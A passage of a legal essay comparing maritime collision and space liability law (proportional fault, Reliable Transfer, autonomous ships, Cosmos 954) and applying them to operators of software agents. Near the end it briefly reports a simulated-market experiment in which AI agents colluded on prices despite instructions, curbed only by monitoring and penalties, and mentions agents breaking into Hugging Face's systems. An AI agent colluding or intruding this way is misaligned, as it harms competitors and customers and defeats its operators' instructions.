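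Article 2 replaced various national rules. According to La Chambre, the lower house of the Belgian parliament, some countries used to halve the damage when the cause was in doubt, while others divided it according to the value of each ship. The article applies even if one ship was at anchor, so if a storm drives a well-run ship into an anchored one, the owner of the anchored ship pays to repair it.

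Some of the minor provisions would suit software agents well. Article 13 extends the rules to damage caused without contact, as when one ship's bad manoeuvre forces another onto the rocks. Article 5 makes a ship liable for the mistakes of its pilot, a local navigator who guides it through difficult waters, even if the law required the ship to take one. Article 8 requires each captain to help the other ship after a collision and, as far as possible, to give it their own ship's name and home port.

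Suppose ship A loses $10 million in a collision and ship B loses $2 million. A court puts 25% of the fault on A and 75% on B. The total loss is $12 million, of which B should bear 75%, or $9 million. B has already lost $2 million, so it pays A the other $7 million.

Under equal division, each ship would bear $6 million, so B would pay A only $4 million. If each ship were strictly liable for the other's damage, B would owe $10 million and A would owe $2 million, so B would pay a net $8 million. The table adds a case in which the degrees of fault are reversed.

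| Rule | B pays A if B was 75% at fault | B pays A if B was 25% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fault | $7 million | $1 million |
| Equal division when both are at fault | $4 million | $4 million |
| Mutual strict liability | $8 million | $8 million |
| Negligence with contributory negligence defence | Nothing | Nothing |

Only proportional fault gives different results in the two columns. Under mutual strict liability, B pays $8 million even when the collision was mostly A's fault, because A suffered the more expensive damage.

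### Why American courts kept the equal split

The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. Its courts kept dividing losses equally between ships that were both at fault until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975).

The case began one night in December 1968, when the *Mary A. Whalen*, a small tanker carrying fuel oil, ran aground outside New York Harbor. A breakwater light that the Coast Guard was supposed to maintain had gone out. The captain had a lookout, a chart, a searchlight, a radiotelephone and radar, but he set a new course without knowing where he was. The trial judge put 25% of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75% on the ship, but had to make the government pay half of the damage.

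Most commentators trace the equal split to the Laws of Oleron, a sea code of about 1150. When a moving ship struck an anchored one, the two owners shared the damage equally if the moving ship's crew swore it was an accident. The rule seems to have treated a collision as a shared misfortune. By 1815, English judges were applying the split when both ships were to blame. A Scottish court divided a loss by degree of blame, but the House of Lords overruled it in 1824.

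The U.S. Supreme Court adopted England's equal-split rule in 1855, partly to follow English law and partly because it expected the rule to encourage care on both ships. England switched to proportional shares in 1911. American judges increasingly disliked the old rule, but the lower courts felt bound by it. Learned Hand, the judge known for his formula for negligence, called it a "vestigial relic" and complained in one case that the fair division would have been about five to one.

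The Senate twice failed to ratify the Convention, but the Supreme Court found that this had little to do with proportional fault. The English translation was poor, and cargo owners opposed a provision that would have cost them money.

Supporters of the equal split argued that degrees of fault are hard to measure, and that owners who know they will each pay half can settle without a trial. The Court replied that other maritime countries had measured fault for decades without serious trouble. American judges also had some experience with it. *In re Companhia De Navegacao Lloyd Brasileiro* concerned a 1929 collision to which the Convention applied, so the court had to consider proportional shares.

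The Court pointed out that under the equal-split rule, an owner much less at fault than the other had good reason to go to trial rather than settle. Courts sometimes ignored a minor fault when the other ship's was glaring, so the less careless owner might pay nothing. If the faults were about equal, the parties could settle just as easily under a proportional rule.

Another American doctrine made the equal split harsher. A ship that had broken a safety statute had to bear half the loss unless it could prove that its violation could not have been a cause, so a trivial breach could cost an owner millions. Under Britain's *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911*, by contrast, a ship is not liable for loss to which its fault did not contribute.

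The Court unanimously replaced the equal split with shares proportional to fault, keeping equal shares for cases where the faults are equal or a court cannot fairly measure them. Article 4 has almost exactly the same rule. On the trial judge's figures, the government's share of the *Whalen*'s damage would fall from half to a quarter.

The Court also thought proportional shares would do more to encourage care. In theory the difference is small, since Kim and Feldman's proof covers both rules, but captains make mistakes. Under an equal split, once a mistake puts the ship at fault, the owner's share stays at half whether or not the captain then switches on the radar, unless the carelessness becomes so glaring that the other ship's fault no longer counts. Under proportional shares, every further lapse can increase the owner's share.

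### How the Collision Regulations define good conduct

The Convention does not define "fault", so judges rely mostly on the Collision Regulations (COLREGs), the international traffic rules for ships, to decide what counts as fault. Every ship must keep a proper lookout and travel at a safe speed. Two engine-driven ships meeting head-on should both turn right. If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its right must give way, and the second ship should hold its course and speed so that its movements are predictable.

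The ship with priority may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes clear that the other ship is not giving way, and it must do so once the other can no longer avoid the collision alone. This rule gives an agent that sees the other side's mistake a legal reason to respond. Suppose ship B should have given way to ship A, but B's officer was looking at a phone and A's officer noticed the danger too late. Both ships are at fault, B probably more so, and a split of 75% to B and 25% to A would be unsurprising.

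English judges originally compared only how much each ship's fault had contributed to the collision. Teare's *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels* explains that since the mid-1960s they have also considered how blameworthy each fault was. A slightly late turn may contribute a great deal to a collision and still be an understandable mistake, while speeding through fog with nobody on lookout is inexcusable even if the other ship did more to cause the collision.

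There is no formula for combining these considerations, so even with good traffic rules, two judges could reasonably disagree about whether B's share should be 70% or 80%. In the example, that difference would move $1.2 million from one owner to the other.

### Cargo, injuries and oil

The people and goods on board are not steering either ship. The Convention treats them differently from the ships and, oddly, from each other.

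Suppose A was also carrying cargo worth $4 million, all of it lost. Under Article 4, each ship owes the cargo's owner only its own share, so B owes $3 million and A owes $1 million. But the standard rules for carrying goods by sea, which the Convention does not change, generally excuse a carrier for its crew's mistakes in navigation. The owner may therefore have to bear A's $1 million share itself, even though it could not have prevented the loss.

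American law let the cargo owner claim the full $4 million from B, which explains why cargo interests lobbied against the treaty. HMSO's *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913), the official British print, has the French text beside the English. The French is more explicit that the ships owe cargo owners only their own shares, "sans solidarité" (without joint liability).

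For death and personal injury, the ships at fault are jointly and severally liable. If a sailor on A is injured and the loss is $1 million, the sailor can claim all of it from B, and B can then recover $250,000 from A. This rule would suit the pedestrian with the broken wrist, except that it still depends on fault. If neither ship was careless, the sailor recovers nothing under the Convention.

Separate treaties impose strict liability for oil spills. If A is a tanker and its oil ruins a fishery, the people who fish there can claim from A's owner without showing that anyone on board made a mistake. CMI's *Summary of the research of the Comité Maritime International* (2024) lists similar regimes for ships' fuel, hazardous cargo, wreck removal, and the death or injury of passengers. All of them cap what the owner has to pay.

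Maritime law therefore has something close to a two-rule system, but it separates bodily injury from property damage rather than operators from bystanders. The cargo owner gets weaker protection than the sailor, despite being just as helpless. The French traffic law also gives its strongest protection against bodily injury. The difference at sea may be justified because cargo owners are usually businesses that can insure their goods.

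This rule would be an awkward precedent for software, because most victims of software agents lose data or money and so resemble the cargo owner. A customer who had paid the second wholesaler for goods that did not exist would have to claim part of the money from each wholesaler, and would not recover the full amount if either could not pay.

### Can a ship without a crew be at fault?

The Comité Maritime International (CMI) is the association of maritime lawyers that drafted the 1910 Convention. In early 2025, a small group of its members met twice to discuss whether the treaty would work for autonomous ships. According to CMI, they generally agreed that a ship counts as a vessel under the Convention whether a person steers it from shore or it steers itself.

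Fault is harder to apply to an autonomous ship, because lawyers normally take it to mean that somebody should have acted differently, and there may be no such person. CMI's 2024 paper describes navigation software that hundreds of developers may have written years before a collision. But the Convention's rules on shared and sole fault refer to the fault of the vessel, not of a captain or crew member. The group therefore thought that a court could find a ship at fault without identifying a careless individual.

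Countries differ in how easily they could accept that a ship itself can be at fault. Legal systems that descend from the Napoleonic code already allow an object to be "at fault", by which they mean defective, and some countries treat a ship's hidden defects as faults of the vessel. Elsewhere, judges usually look for a human error. The group suggested asking whether what the ship did, including its speed, course and turns, was what the shipping industry and society are entitled to expect.

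It is less clear who should bear the loss when a satellite link fails and the remote operator loses control. The owner may have been unable to foresee the failure or choose the satellite system, and some in the group thought such cases might make up a large share of collisions involving autonomous ships. Others argued that people should answer for the technology they use even if they do not fully understand it. They cited a road haulage treaty under which a carrier cannot avoid liability by blaming a defective lorry.

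An owner will usually be liable for the mistakes of a remote operator, who does much the same job as an officer on board. The owner is much less likely to be liable for a mistake by a software company or shipyard. The Convention does not prevent a victim from suing those companies under ordinary national law, but the victim would have to prove what they did wrong and how it caused the collision.

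### When nobody can find the programming error

The group generally thought that Article 4's fallback of equal shares could apply when investigators believe an autonomous ship's software failed but cannot identify the error. That is right only if the other ship was also at fault, because Article 4 covers shared fault. If the losses are the same as before but ship A is now autonomous and ship B has a crew, the results vary widely.

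| What the court finds | Article | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ship was at fault, or the cause is in doubt | 2 | Nobody |
| Only A was at fault | 3 | A pays B $2 million |
| Only B was at fault | 3 | B pays A $10 million |
| Both were at fault, but the court cannot establish the degrees | 4 | B pays A $4 million |

If the records show that software turned ship A the wrong way, and ship B did nothing wrong, A can be solely at fault even though nobody has found the faulty line of code. If it is unclear from the records whether the software or a freak wave turned A, the cause is in doubt and each ship bears its own loss.

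This gives the owner of a faulty autonomous ship a reason to prefer poor records, since A saves $2 million if the court cannot tell what happened. The group agreed that courts will be able to apportion fault only if AI systems can explain their decisions to investigators, and one participant suggested special rules on handing over documents. Without such rules, Article 2 could protect owners whose software leaves little evidence.

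Article 6 abolishes all legal presumptions of fault in collisions. The group therefore concluded that a national law would violate the Convention if it tried to help victims by presuming the autonomous ship was at fault unless its owner proved otherwise. CMI's 2024 paper had suggested that reversing the burden of proof in some circumstances might be compatible with the treaty, but the group's reading fits the text of Article 6 better.

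A judge can still draw conclusions from the facts. If a car hits a tree on a straight, empty road early in the morning, the judge may infer that the driver fell asleep. If an autonomous ship does something bizarre, the judge may likewise infer that its system was at fault. That inference is based on what the ship did, whereas the forbidden law would require the same conclusion merely because the ship was autonomous.

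### The argument over strict liability

CMI's 2024 paper calls strict liability the "cleanest" option for legal clarity. An owner who introduces a new technology benefits from it and is well placed to prevent accidents. Victims would not have to search for an error in software they have never seen. Above all, strict liability would cover collisions in which the owner, the remote operator and the developers can all show that they took reasonable care. The paper predicts that autonomous ships will make such collisions more common.

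The objections are mostly about fairness between the two ships. An autonomous ship might hold its course as the Collision Regulations require while a crewed ship suddenly turns in front of it. A defence based on the victim's own fault would probably solve that case, but not one where both ships behave identically and only one is liable, because it has no crew.

Some members of the group also worried about punishing owners who invest in technology that reduces risk. Others replied that an owner who takes a risk for profit should carry more of the liability. But some owners may have little choice about adopting the technology, since crews are getting harder to recruit. Strict liability could also tempt an owner to hide that a ship was steering itself when it collided.

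A ship can switch between human and automatic control several times in one voyage, so a special rule for autonomous ships might apply for only parts of the voyage. The group gave the example of a ship whose operator has permission to leave it on autopilot, without a lookout, as long as radar shows nothing within five nautical miles. Many ships already have the technology for this. The group thought the standard of care for autonomous ships should not be much higher than for other ships, partly because a very high standard would in effect be strict liability.

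Strict liability would require changing the Convention, which is explicitly based on fault. The fairness objections seem strong when two ships have behaved similarly and each could have avoided the other, but they are weak when an autonomous ship hits a crewed one because of a glitch that no crew would have produced. Under the current rule, if the autonomous ship's owner took every reasonable precaution and the court does not treat the glitch itself as a fault of the vessel, the crewed ship's owner pays for a kind of accident that its own ship could not have caused.

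The 2024 paper describes a narrower option, under which a ship's owner would be liable for defects whether or not the owner knew about them. A ship would be defective if it lacked the safety that the maritime world is reasonably entitled to expect. The duty would be ongoing, so a once-safe ship might become defective if its owner stopped updating its software. A rule about defects could cover crewed ships too, which would answer the complaint about singling out new technology. But courts would have to separate technical failures from human mistakes, which would be difficult, according to the paper.

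### Reform in 2026

The Convention may change in this direction. Another CMI working group has been reviewing the treaty since 2022 and plans a protocol, an addition that countries could join without giving up the original. CMI reports that by November 2025 the group had decided to include amendments on the definition of a vessel, the concept of fault, recoverable damages and strict liability for defects in a colliding ship.

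The group had also dropped the most controversial proposals. It will not amend the rules on joint or strict liability to third parties, on board or not, so cargo owners would still have to collect a share from each ship. It rejected compulsory insurance and direct claims against insurers, although Rares had argued in *The Collision Convention 1910* for letting third parties sue the insurers of wrecked or abandoned ships.

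The working group hoped to present a draft in Rio de Janeiro in May 2026, and CMI (2026) scheduled a closed meeting for it there on 12 May. National associations and CMI's Assembly must consider a final draft before CMI can adopt it, and countries must then decide whether to join. The 1910 rules will therefore apply for some time yet.

Safety regulation has moved faster. On 22 May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) notes that the code does not address liability. The code could still affect liability, because CMI's group expected courts to use such guidance when deciding what a reasonable autonomous ship would have done.

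The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* explains that the code covers individual automated functions even on ships with a crew, and that a human captain remains responsible for the ship. The captain may be ashore but must be able to intervene. For now, a court can therefore usually ask whether a particular person should have intervened. The court may excuse that person if the ship sent wrong information or the connection was slow.

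The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* reports, based on a February draft, that the code incorporates the Collision Regulations. Autonomous and crewed ships would then follow the same traffic rules, making their faults much easier to compare.

Countries will now gain experience with the code before IMO makes a version of it compulsory. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) gives 2030 as the target for adopting the compulsory code and 2032 for bringing it into force. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Practical evidence is still scarce, since IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited.

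### From ships to software agents

Proportional shares, with equal shares as a fallback, could work well between the two wholesalers. Suppose the corrupted stock records cost the second wholesaler $40,000, and a court finds it 60% at fault for keeping a poor backup and accepting odd orders. The first wholesaler would pay the other 40%, or $16,000. The second would still have a good reason to improve its backups, and the first would have a good reason to check its orders.

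The idea that a vessel can be at fault may be even more useful, because it avoids much of the difficulty of treating an agent as an employee. Maritime law assigns fault to the ship and makes its owner pay, and a legislature could do the same for agents and their operators.

The article on pilots also suggests who should be liable when one agent brings in another. If a purchasing agent brings in a formatting agent from another company, the purchasing agent's operator would answer for the formatting agent's mistakes, just as a shipowner answers for the pilot's. This seems fair to the victim, who can't know which helpers the agent used. It may be hard on a small operator whose agent picked a reputable helper, but the operator could try to recover the money from the helper's supplier.

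Software agents have no equivalent of the Collision Regulations. When two ships cross, both captains know which should give way, and a judge can later check whether it did. No established rule determines whether the purchasing agent should have used a standard format or the inventory agent should have rejected the order. Courts would have to work out standards of conduct for software agents case by case, and until they did, percentages of fault would be much less predictable.

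Shipowners disputing $7 million can also afford experts to reconstruct the last ten minutes before a collision, while operators disputing a $300 mistake by an agent cannot. For small losses, the old American rule may be worth reviving. If both operators were careless, they would split the loss equally without arguing about percentages, and each could still avoid paying for the other's loss by being careful. The unfairness of equal division, which troubled the Supreme Court, matters less when each operator's share is $150.

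Ships are also easier to identify than software agents. They have names and registered owners, and under the Convention their captains are supposed to exchange details after a collision. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems. A duty to stop and identify oneself would be valuable for software operators too, but it would do little good if the operator did not know what its agent had done.

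Even when the operator is known and clearly at fault, a claimant may find it harder to collect than in shipping. Shipowners can usually cap their liability and commonly belong to mutual insurance associations, so a successful claimant has a good chance of being paid. The Convention also mainly covers damage to ships and to the people and property on board, so adopting its percentages would not settle whether a company can recover purely financial losses.

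The treatment of anchored ships may be the hardest part to apply to agents. A ship at anchor today will probably be moving next week and endangering others. Its owner can reasonably accept that nobody pays for a collision without fault, because over the years the rule will sometimes deny the owner compensation and sometimes spare the owner from paying it. The two wholesalers are in much the same position if both run agents all the time. The small hotel whose booking page crashed under a travel company's agents runs none of its own, so it gets nothing in return for bearing its own losses.

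## How space law separates collisions in orbit from damage on the ground

When a satellite falls on a farmer's barn, the damage is to someone who runs nothing in orbit. Space law treats that accident differently from a collision between two satellites. Under the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, usually known as the Liability Convention, a country pays for damage its satellite causes on the ground even if it took every care. It pays for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault.

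This is close to the combination that worked best for the pedestrian and the two robot operators. But in more than fifty years countries have made only one claim under the Convention, and that was for damage on the ground.

### One collision, four articles

Liability falls on the "launching State", which can be the country that launches an object or arranges its launch, or the country whose territory or facility is used. Several countries can qualify at once, and if they launched the object jointly, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them. Countries are also liable for private companies' space objects. If a SpaceX rocket launched from the United States crashed abroad, the US government could owe compensation under the Convention, but SpaceX would not (Perry, 2025, *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*).

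The main rules, in the text published by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, are these:

- Under Article II, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight.
- Under Article III, it is liable for damage elsewhere to another state's space object only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.
- Under Article IV, if a collision between two states' objects also harms a third state, the first two are jointly and severally liable to it. Liability is absolute if the harm is on the ground or to an aircraft, and depends on fault if the harm is in orbit. The first two states then share the bill according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the shares.
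- Under Article VI, a launching state escapes absolute liability to the extent that it proves the claimant's side caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. It loses this defence if its own activities violated international law.

Suppose country A's satellite, worth $100 million, collides with country B's, worth $60 million, destroying both. Falling fragments do $8 million of damage to a factory in country C, and another fragment wrecks country D's $40 million weather satellite. A's controllers ignored a warning and B's reacted slowly, so a tribunal puts 75% of the fault on A and 25% on B.

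C can claim its whole $8 million from either A or B without proving how the collision happened. If B pays, it then recovers $6 million from A. Part of the damage, say $2 million, might have arisen because the factory's managers restarted production with toxic fragments still inside. C's claim would then fall to $6 million if the tribunal considered that gross negligence, but ordinary carelessness would not reduce it.

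D can also claim its whole loss from either country, but only because somebody was at fault. A and B's claims against each other fall under Article III, which has no rule for dividing a loss when both were at fault. A tribunal would probably apply the same percentages. A would bear $120 million of the $160 million that the two countries lost, so it would pay B $20 million.

| Victim | A 75% at fault, B 25% | Nobody can prove fault |
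|---|---|---|
| A and B | A pays B $20 million | Each bears its own loss |
| C, on the ground | Receives $8 million: $6 million from A and $2 million from B in the end | Receives $8 million: $4 million from each in the end |
| D, in orbit | Receives $40 million: $30 million from A and $10 million from B in the end | Receives nothing |

D did no more to cause the collision than C did, yet in the last column D bears its whole loss. The Convention treats victims differently according to where the damage happens, rather than according to their role in the accident, as a rule for bystanders would.

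Unlike the European product directive, the Convention covers companies' property as well as individuals'. But it covers only physical harm, and it excludes harm to the launching state's own nationals and to foreigners who take part in the operation. Participants in a launch also commonly waive claims against each other by contract.

### The drafters' reasons

The United States first wanted absolute liability for damage both on the ground and in space. In 1968 it instead submitted a text, based on Hungarian and Japanese proposals, that required fault for damage between spacecraft. Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, reports that the distinction then gained general acceptance. People on the ground cannot protect themselves from the danger, whereas those who operate in space know the risks, and the negotiators could presume that they had accepted them.

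Aircraft were harder to classify. Passengers have not agreed to the risk of a falling spacecraft and their pilot can't dodge it, but a pilot can carelessly fly near a launch site. Italy proposed presuming fault on the spacecraft's side. The final text gives aircraft the same protection as people on the ground.

Dembling, who had served on the American delegation that negotiated two earlier space treaties, gives further reasons for the strict rule in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities*. To prove negligence, a claimant would have to find the malfunction in a machine with a huge number of interconnected parts, and some of the data might be secret. Even if the law presumed negligence, a tribunal would still have to decide what was reasonable in an activity with hardly any track record. Dembling also thought that the country that gets most of the benefit from an unusually dangerous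 activity should carry the risk.

Dembling objected to strict liability for collisions in orbit because one owner would receive more money just for having the more valuable spacecraft. In the example, A would owe B $60 million and B would owe A $100 million, so B would pay a net $40 million for a collision that was mostly A's fault. Dembling preferred the approach of the 1910 treaty on ship collisions, including its rule that each side bears its own loss if nobody can prove fault.

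These reasons fit the economic case for two standards fairly well, although the drafters seem to have thought more about who should bear the risk than about the number of launches.

But a fault rule works only if a tribunal can tell who was careless, and Dembling's argument about proof applies in orbit too. A claimant who cannot find out why a spacecraft fell is unlikely to find it easier to learn why two collided hundreds of kilometres up. The drafters may not have worried about this because collisions seemed so unlikely. Hertzfeld (2010), in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, explains that they thought of space as very large and almost empty, and simply applied the usual rule for two colliding vehicles.

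### Canada's claim over Cosmos 954

In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canadian teams searched for the pieces until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, and some gave off lethal radiation.

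The operation cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the copy of the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) kept by Japan's space agency, JAXA. According to *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), Canada claimed only the extra costs, leaving out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and the cost of American help. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and just over a fifth of the total cost.

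The strict rule seems to have helped Canada, which never had to show what had gone wrong inside a secret Soviet satellite. Soviet officials had also admitted that the debris was theirs. But the countries could still argue about the kind of loss. The debris had fallen on uninhabited land and injured nobody, so Canada sought the cost of the clean-up. It argued that making the land unfit for use with radioactive debris amounted to property damage, and that it had a duty to limit the harm.

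The settlement did not resolve that argument. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, notes that the Soviet Union never explicitly accepted liability under the Convention. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space, which include the cost of search, recovery and clean-up in compensation. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi considers them very important for interpreting the Convention.

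Hugging Face's clean-up costs after the OpenAI break-in raise a similar question. A legislature could settle it in advance by adopting a sentence like the General Assembly's.

Falling objects have done very little damage, so the shortage of other claims does not prove that the ground rule has failed. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper report of at least 45 cases in which one country's space debris was found on another's territory, with a Cuban cow the only casualty.

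### Why nobody claimed over Iridium and Cosmos

On 10 February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Kosmos-2251, collided with Iridium-33, a working American satellite, 776 kilometres above the Earth. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris in Outer Space* puts the impact speed at about 42,000 kilometres an hour. The collision produced more than 2,000 pieces at least 10 centimetres long, each capable of destroying another satellite, but no claim is known to have followed.

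The United States could have argued that Russia was careless to leave a dead satellite in a useful orbit, and Russia could have replied that only the American satellite could still move out of the way. Both arguments are plausible, and the Convention offers almost no help in choosing between them. It doesn't define fault, and it sets no standard of care for activities in orbit, as Dennerley points out in *State liability for space object collisions*. *Space Liability*, from the International Institute of Space Law, likewise describes the tests for degrees of fault as still unsettled.

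Orbit has no binding traffic rules like the Collision Regulations, which a judge can consult in a case about ships. The UN's guidelines recommend that operators release as little debris as possible and avoid break-ups. The guidelines are voluntary, and Russia created more debris in 2021 by testing a weapon on a satellite. National regulators impose some binding rules. The American communications regulator, for example, requires operators to move satellites out of the busy geostationary orbit at the end of their working lives. Perry suggests that a national court might treat a breach of such standards as evidence of negligence, or even as negligence in itself.

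Evidence is also scarce. Investigators generally can't recover the wreckage and often can't tell where a fragment came from. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million pieces of debris are at least a centimetre across, while surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects. Fragments also drift and collide again. Perry adds that countries leave many military satellites off the public register. Even a paint chip can seriously damage a satellite, but Hertzfeld worries that a court might not accept that it is a "space object".

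Everybody knew which two satellites had collided, so the difficulty of tracing debris cannot explain why nobody made a claim over the loss of Iridium-33. Tracing matters more if one of the smaller fragments hits another satellite.

The Convention also allows only states to make claims. If a company in one country damages the satellite of a company in another, the second company must persuade its government to claim against the first company's government. A government that launches many satellites of its own might not want to set a precedent.

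The claims process is also slow and weak. A country normally has one year to make its claim, starting from the damage or from when it identifies the launching state. If a further year of negotiation fails, either side can insist on a three-member commission, though countries have never set one up. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

The Convention allows victims to go to national courts instead, but this may not help much after a collision in orbit. Perry concludes that American law bars suits over such collisions against both the United States and foreign governments. Courts might also decline to hear a case against a private operator, because no country has sovereignty in space.

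We can't tell which of these obstacles mattered most in 2009, because the fault rule has rarely been tested and governments may have had diplomatic reasons not to bring a claim. Still, a government that wanted to claim would have faced all of them except the problem of tracing.

### When an outsider takes over the satellite

Suppose an outsider broke into A's control system and caused the collision by steering A's satellite into B's. The Convention has no exception for this, so A and B are both absolutely liable to C for the damage on the ground, even though B's satellite was only hit. If neither country was at fault, they would probably split the $8 million equally. The outsider's own country owes nothing under the Convention unless it was a launching state of one of the satellites.

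To recover for its lost satellite, B would have to prove fault, for example that A had protected its control system badly. D would have to prove fault too.

Perry accepts that this makes sense for compensating victims on the ground, since governments can afford to pay. But he objects that it lets the culprit escape liability, treats a country that did nothing wrong unfairly, and gives that country too much reason to avoid space activity. The law of the sea instead generally holds whoever controls a captured ship responsible for it.

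National law can partly correct the mismatch between who pays and who was in control. Austria, Denmark, the United Kingdom and several other countries let the government recover its payment from the private operator whose activity caused the damage. That puts the cost on a company that could have improved its security, but it still does not make the hijacker pay.

The same problem arises if a hacker takes over the grocer's delivery robot and drives it into the pedestrian. She should not have to find the hacker before anyone compensates her for her injured wrist. The grocer chose the robot and how to secure it, so the grocer should pay her first. It should then be able to recover the money from the hacker, or from the robot's developer if the developer carelessly left the flaw that let the hacker in. Perry's objection about too much deterrence is strongest when the grocer could have done nothing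 to prevent the attack.

The answer should be different if a thief copies the grocer's software and runs it on another robot. The grocer may have been careless to let the software escape, but it is not operating the thief's robot. Space law handles this distinction poorly, because a launching state remains liable even after someone else buys the satellite. Some countries therefore require permission for a sale, which they can refuse unless the buyer promises to reimburse them for later claims. For agents, it seems simpler to hold whoever is currently running them liable.

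### Proposals for orbit

Hertzfeld would make launching states strictly liable to uninvolved satellites such as D's. D would then recover its $40 million even if A and B had both been careful. The rule would apply only to future objects, since it would be unfair to impose it on those already in orbit. He expects the rule to encourage countries to require insurance, track their objects better and keep old satellites manoeuvrable.

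This proposal fits the test for bystanders suggested earlier. The fragment would have done the same damage if D's satellite had been switched off, so D was not a participant in the accident. The counterargument is that D also puts objects into orbit that might break up and hit someone else. That seems a good reason for a fault rule between two countries with similar fleets, but a poor one if D has one satellite and A has thousands.

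A strict rule still requires D to trace the fragment. For debris that nobody can identify, Perry considers three ways to pay:

- Satellite owners could insure themselves. They would receive compensation, but the countries that created the debris would have no reason to create less.
- Countries could pay into a fund according to how much debris they expect each launch to produce. Perry doubts that anyone could estimate this well, and a country that had already paid would have less reason to be careful afterwards. The fund would also start with too little money to cover decades of existing debris.
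- Each country could pay according to its share of the debris, a rule known as market-share liability. If A had produced 40% of the identifiable debris, it would pay $16 million of D's $40 million loss.

Perry thinks the last option would compensate victims and give countries some reason to produce less debris or remove what is already there. But natural objects also hit satellites, and nobody knows exactly how often. Amending the Convention would also be politically difficult. He has similar doubts about the prospects of other scholars' suggestion to shift the burden of proof.

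Market-share liability would be harder to apply to agents than to space debris. A country's share of the debris is a rough measure of the danger it has created. The number of agents a company runs is a much poorer measure, because a hundred badly configured agents could do more harm than a hundred thousand well-configured ones.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog proposes a binding treaty with fines for creating debris, together with better sensors. A fine would not require anyone to track a fragment for twenty years to find out what it hit. It would discourage break-ups but would not compensate D unless the money went to victims.

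### Satellites that steer themselves

Satellites that make their own decisions will add to the difficulties. Chatzipanagiotis (2020) argues in *Whose Fault Is It?* that machine learning makes a spacecraft's behaviour largely unpredictable, so the fault of its launching state becomes even harder to define.

A owes C the same $8 million for damage on the ground whether a person or a program was steering. In orbit, the wording of Article III could be a serious obstacle to a claim, because it requires fault by the launching state or by persons it is responsible for. The space treaty has no equivalent of the 1910 shipping treaty's references to the fault of the vessel.

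Suppose two self-steering satellites detect each other, both turn the same way, and collide. Each turn might have been sensible if the other satellite had held its course. A claimant would have to show that somebody was careless in approving the software or in failing to coordinate with the other operator. A right-of-way rule would make this much easier, because a tribunal could see from the tracking data which satellite should have held its course, without having to understand why either program turned. Under Article III, the tribunal would still have to connect the mistake to a person or a state.

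### What this means for agents

The two wholesalers could end up in the same position as A and B. The law might entitle the second wholesaler to compensation if the first was careless, but without agreed rules of conduct or a reliable record of the exchange, the claim would probably fail, leaving the second wholesaler with the loss.

A fault rule that nobody can enforce gives operators the same incentives as no liability, although they might be slow to realise it. When there was no liability, neither robot operator took care. Some operators would presumably still take care to protect their own equipment, as satellite owners do.

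Agents have some advantages over satellites. A harmed company can sue in its own name, and many courts can order the other side to hand over its records. Accidents between agents will also be far more common than collisions in orbit have been, so courts will have more chances to develop standards. The problem may therefore be worst in the early years, before courts have decided many cases. Legislators could shorten that period by requiring operators to keep records and by adopting a few simple conventions, such as that an agent must reject any order it cannot read.

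The pedestrian's claim would depend less on this. If the operators are strictly liable to her, she only has to show whose robots were involved and that they injured her.

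## Deciding whether an autonomous agent was at fault

A court applying a fault rule to the corrupted inventory first has to choose whose conduct to judge. It could look at what the purchasing agent did, at how the first wholesaler chose and supervised the agent, or at how the developer designed and tested it. This choice can affect both whether the court finds fault and who pays.

### The agent, its operator and its developer

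Judging the agent's act means asking whether sending those orders in that format was reasonable, regardless of what happened inside the software. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes placing legal duties, though not rights, on agents themselves, which would give this question direct legal force. Current law imposes no such duties, so a finding that the agent acted unreasonably matters only if another rule connects the act to a person or company.

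Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish between how an operator selects an agent and how it supervises that agent, as employment law does. The first wholesaler might have selected the agent carelessly, for instance by never checking that it could handle orders to other companies' software. It might also have supervised the agent badly afterwards. If the purchasing agent hands the formatting to another agent, Gabison and Xian would treat that choice as a question of supervision. More dangerous tasks need closer supervision, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials should be supervised more closely than an agent that books a holiday.

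An agent's earlier failures also matter. Ramakrishnan describes a case in which New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The bank knew, or should have known, from past behaviour that the employee posed a special risk. The outsider's loss was purely financial, so the case is encouraging for a wholesaler with ruined records. If the purchasing agent had already garbled a batch in the spring, the first wholesaler would have trouble justifying its failure to supervise the agent in the summer.

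Written instructions to an agent, such as telling it to use standard formats, may be weak evidence that its operator took care. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports an experiment in a simulated market where telling agents not to collude on prices had no measurable effect, but a system that monitored and penalized them reduced collusion.

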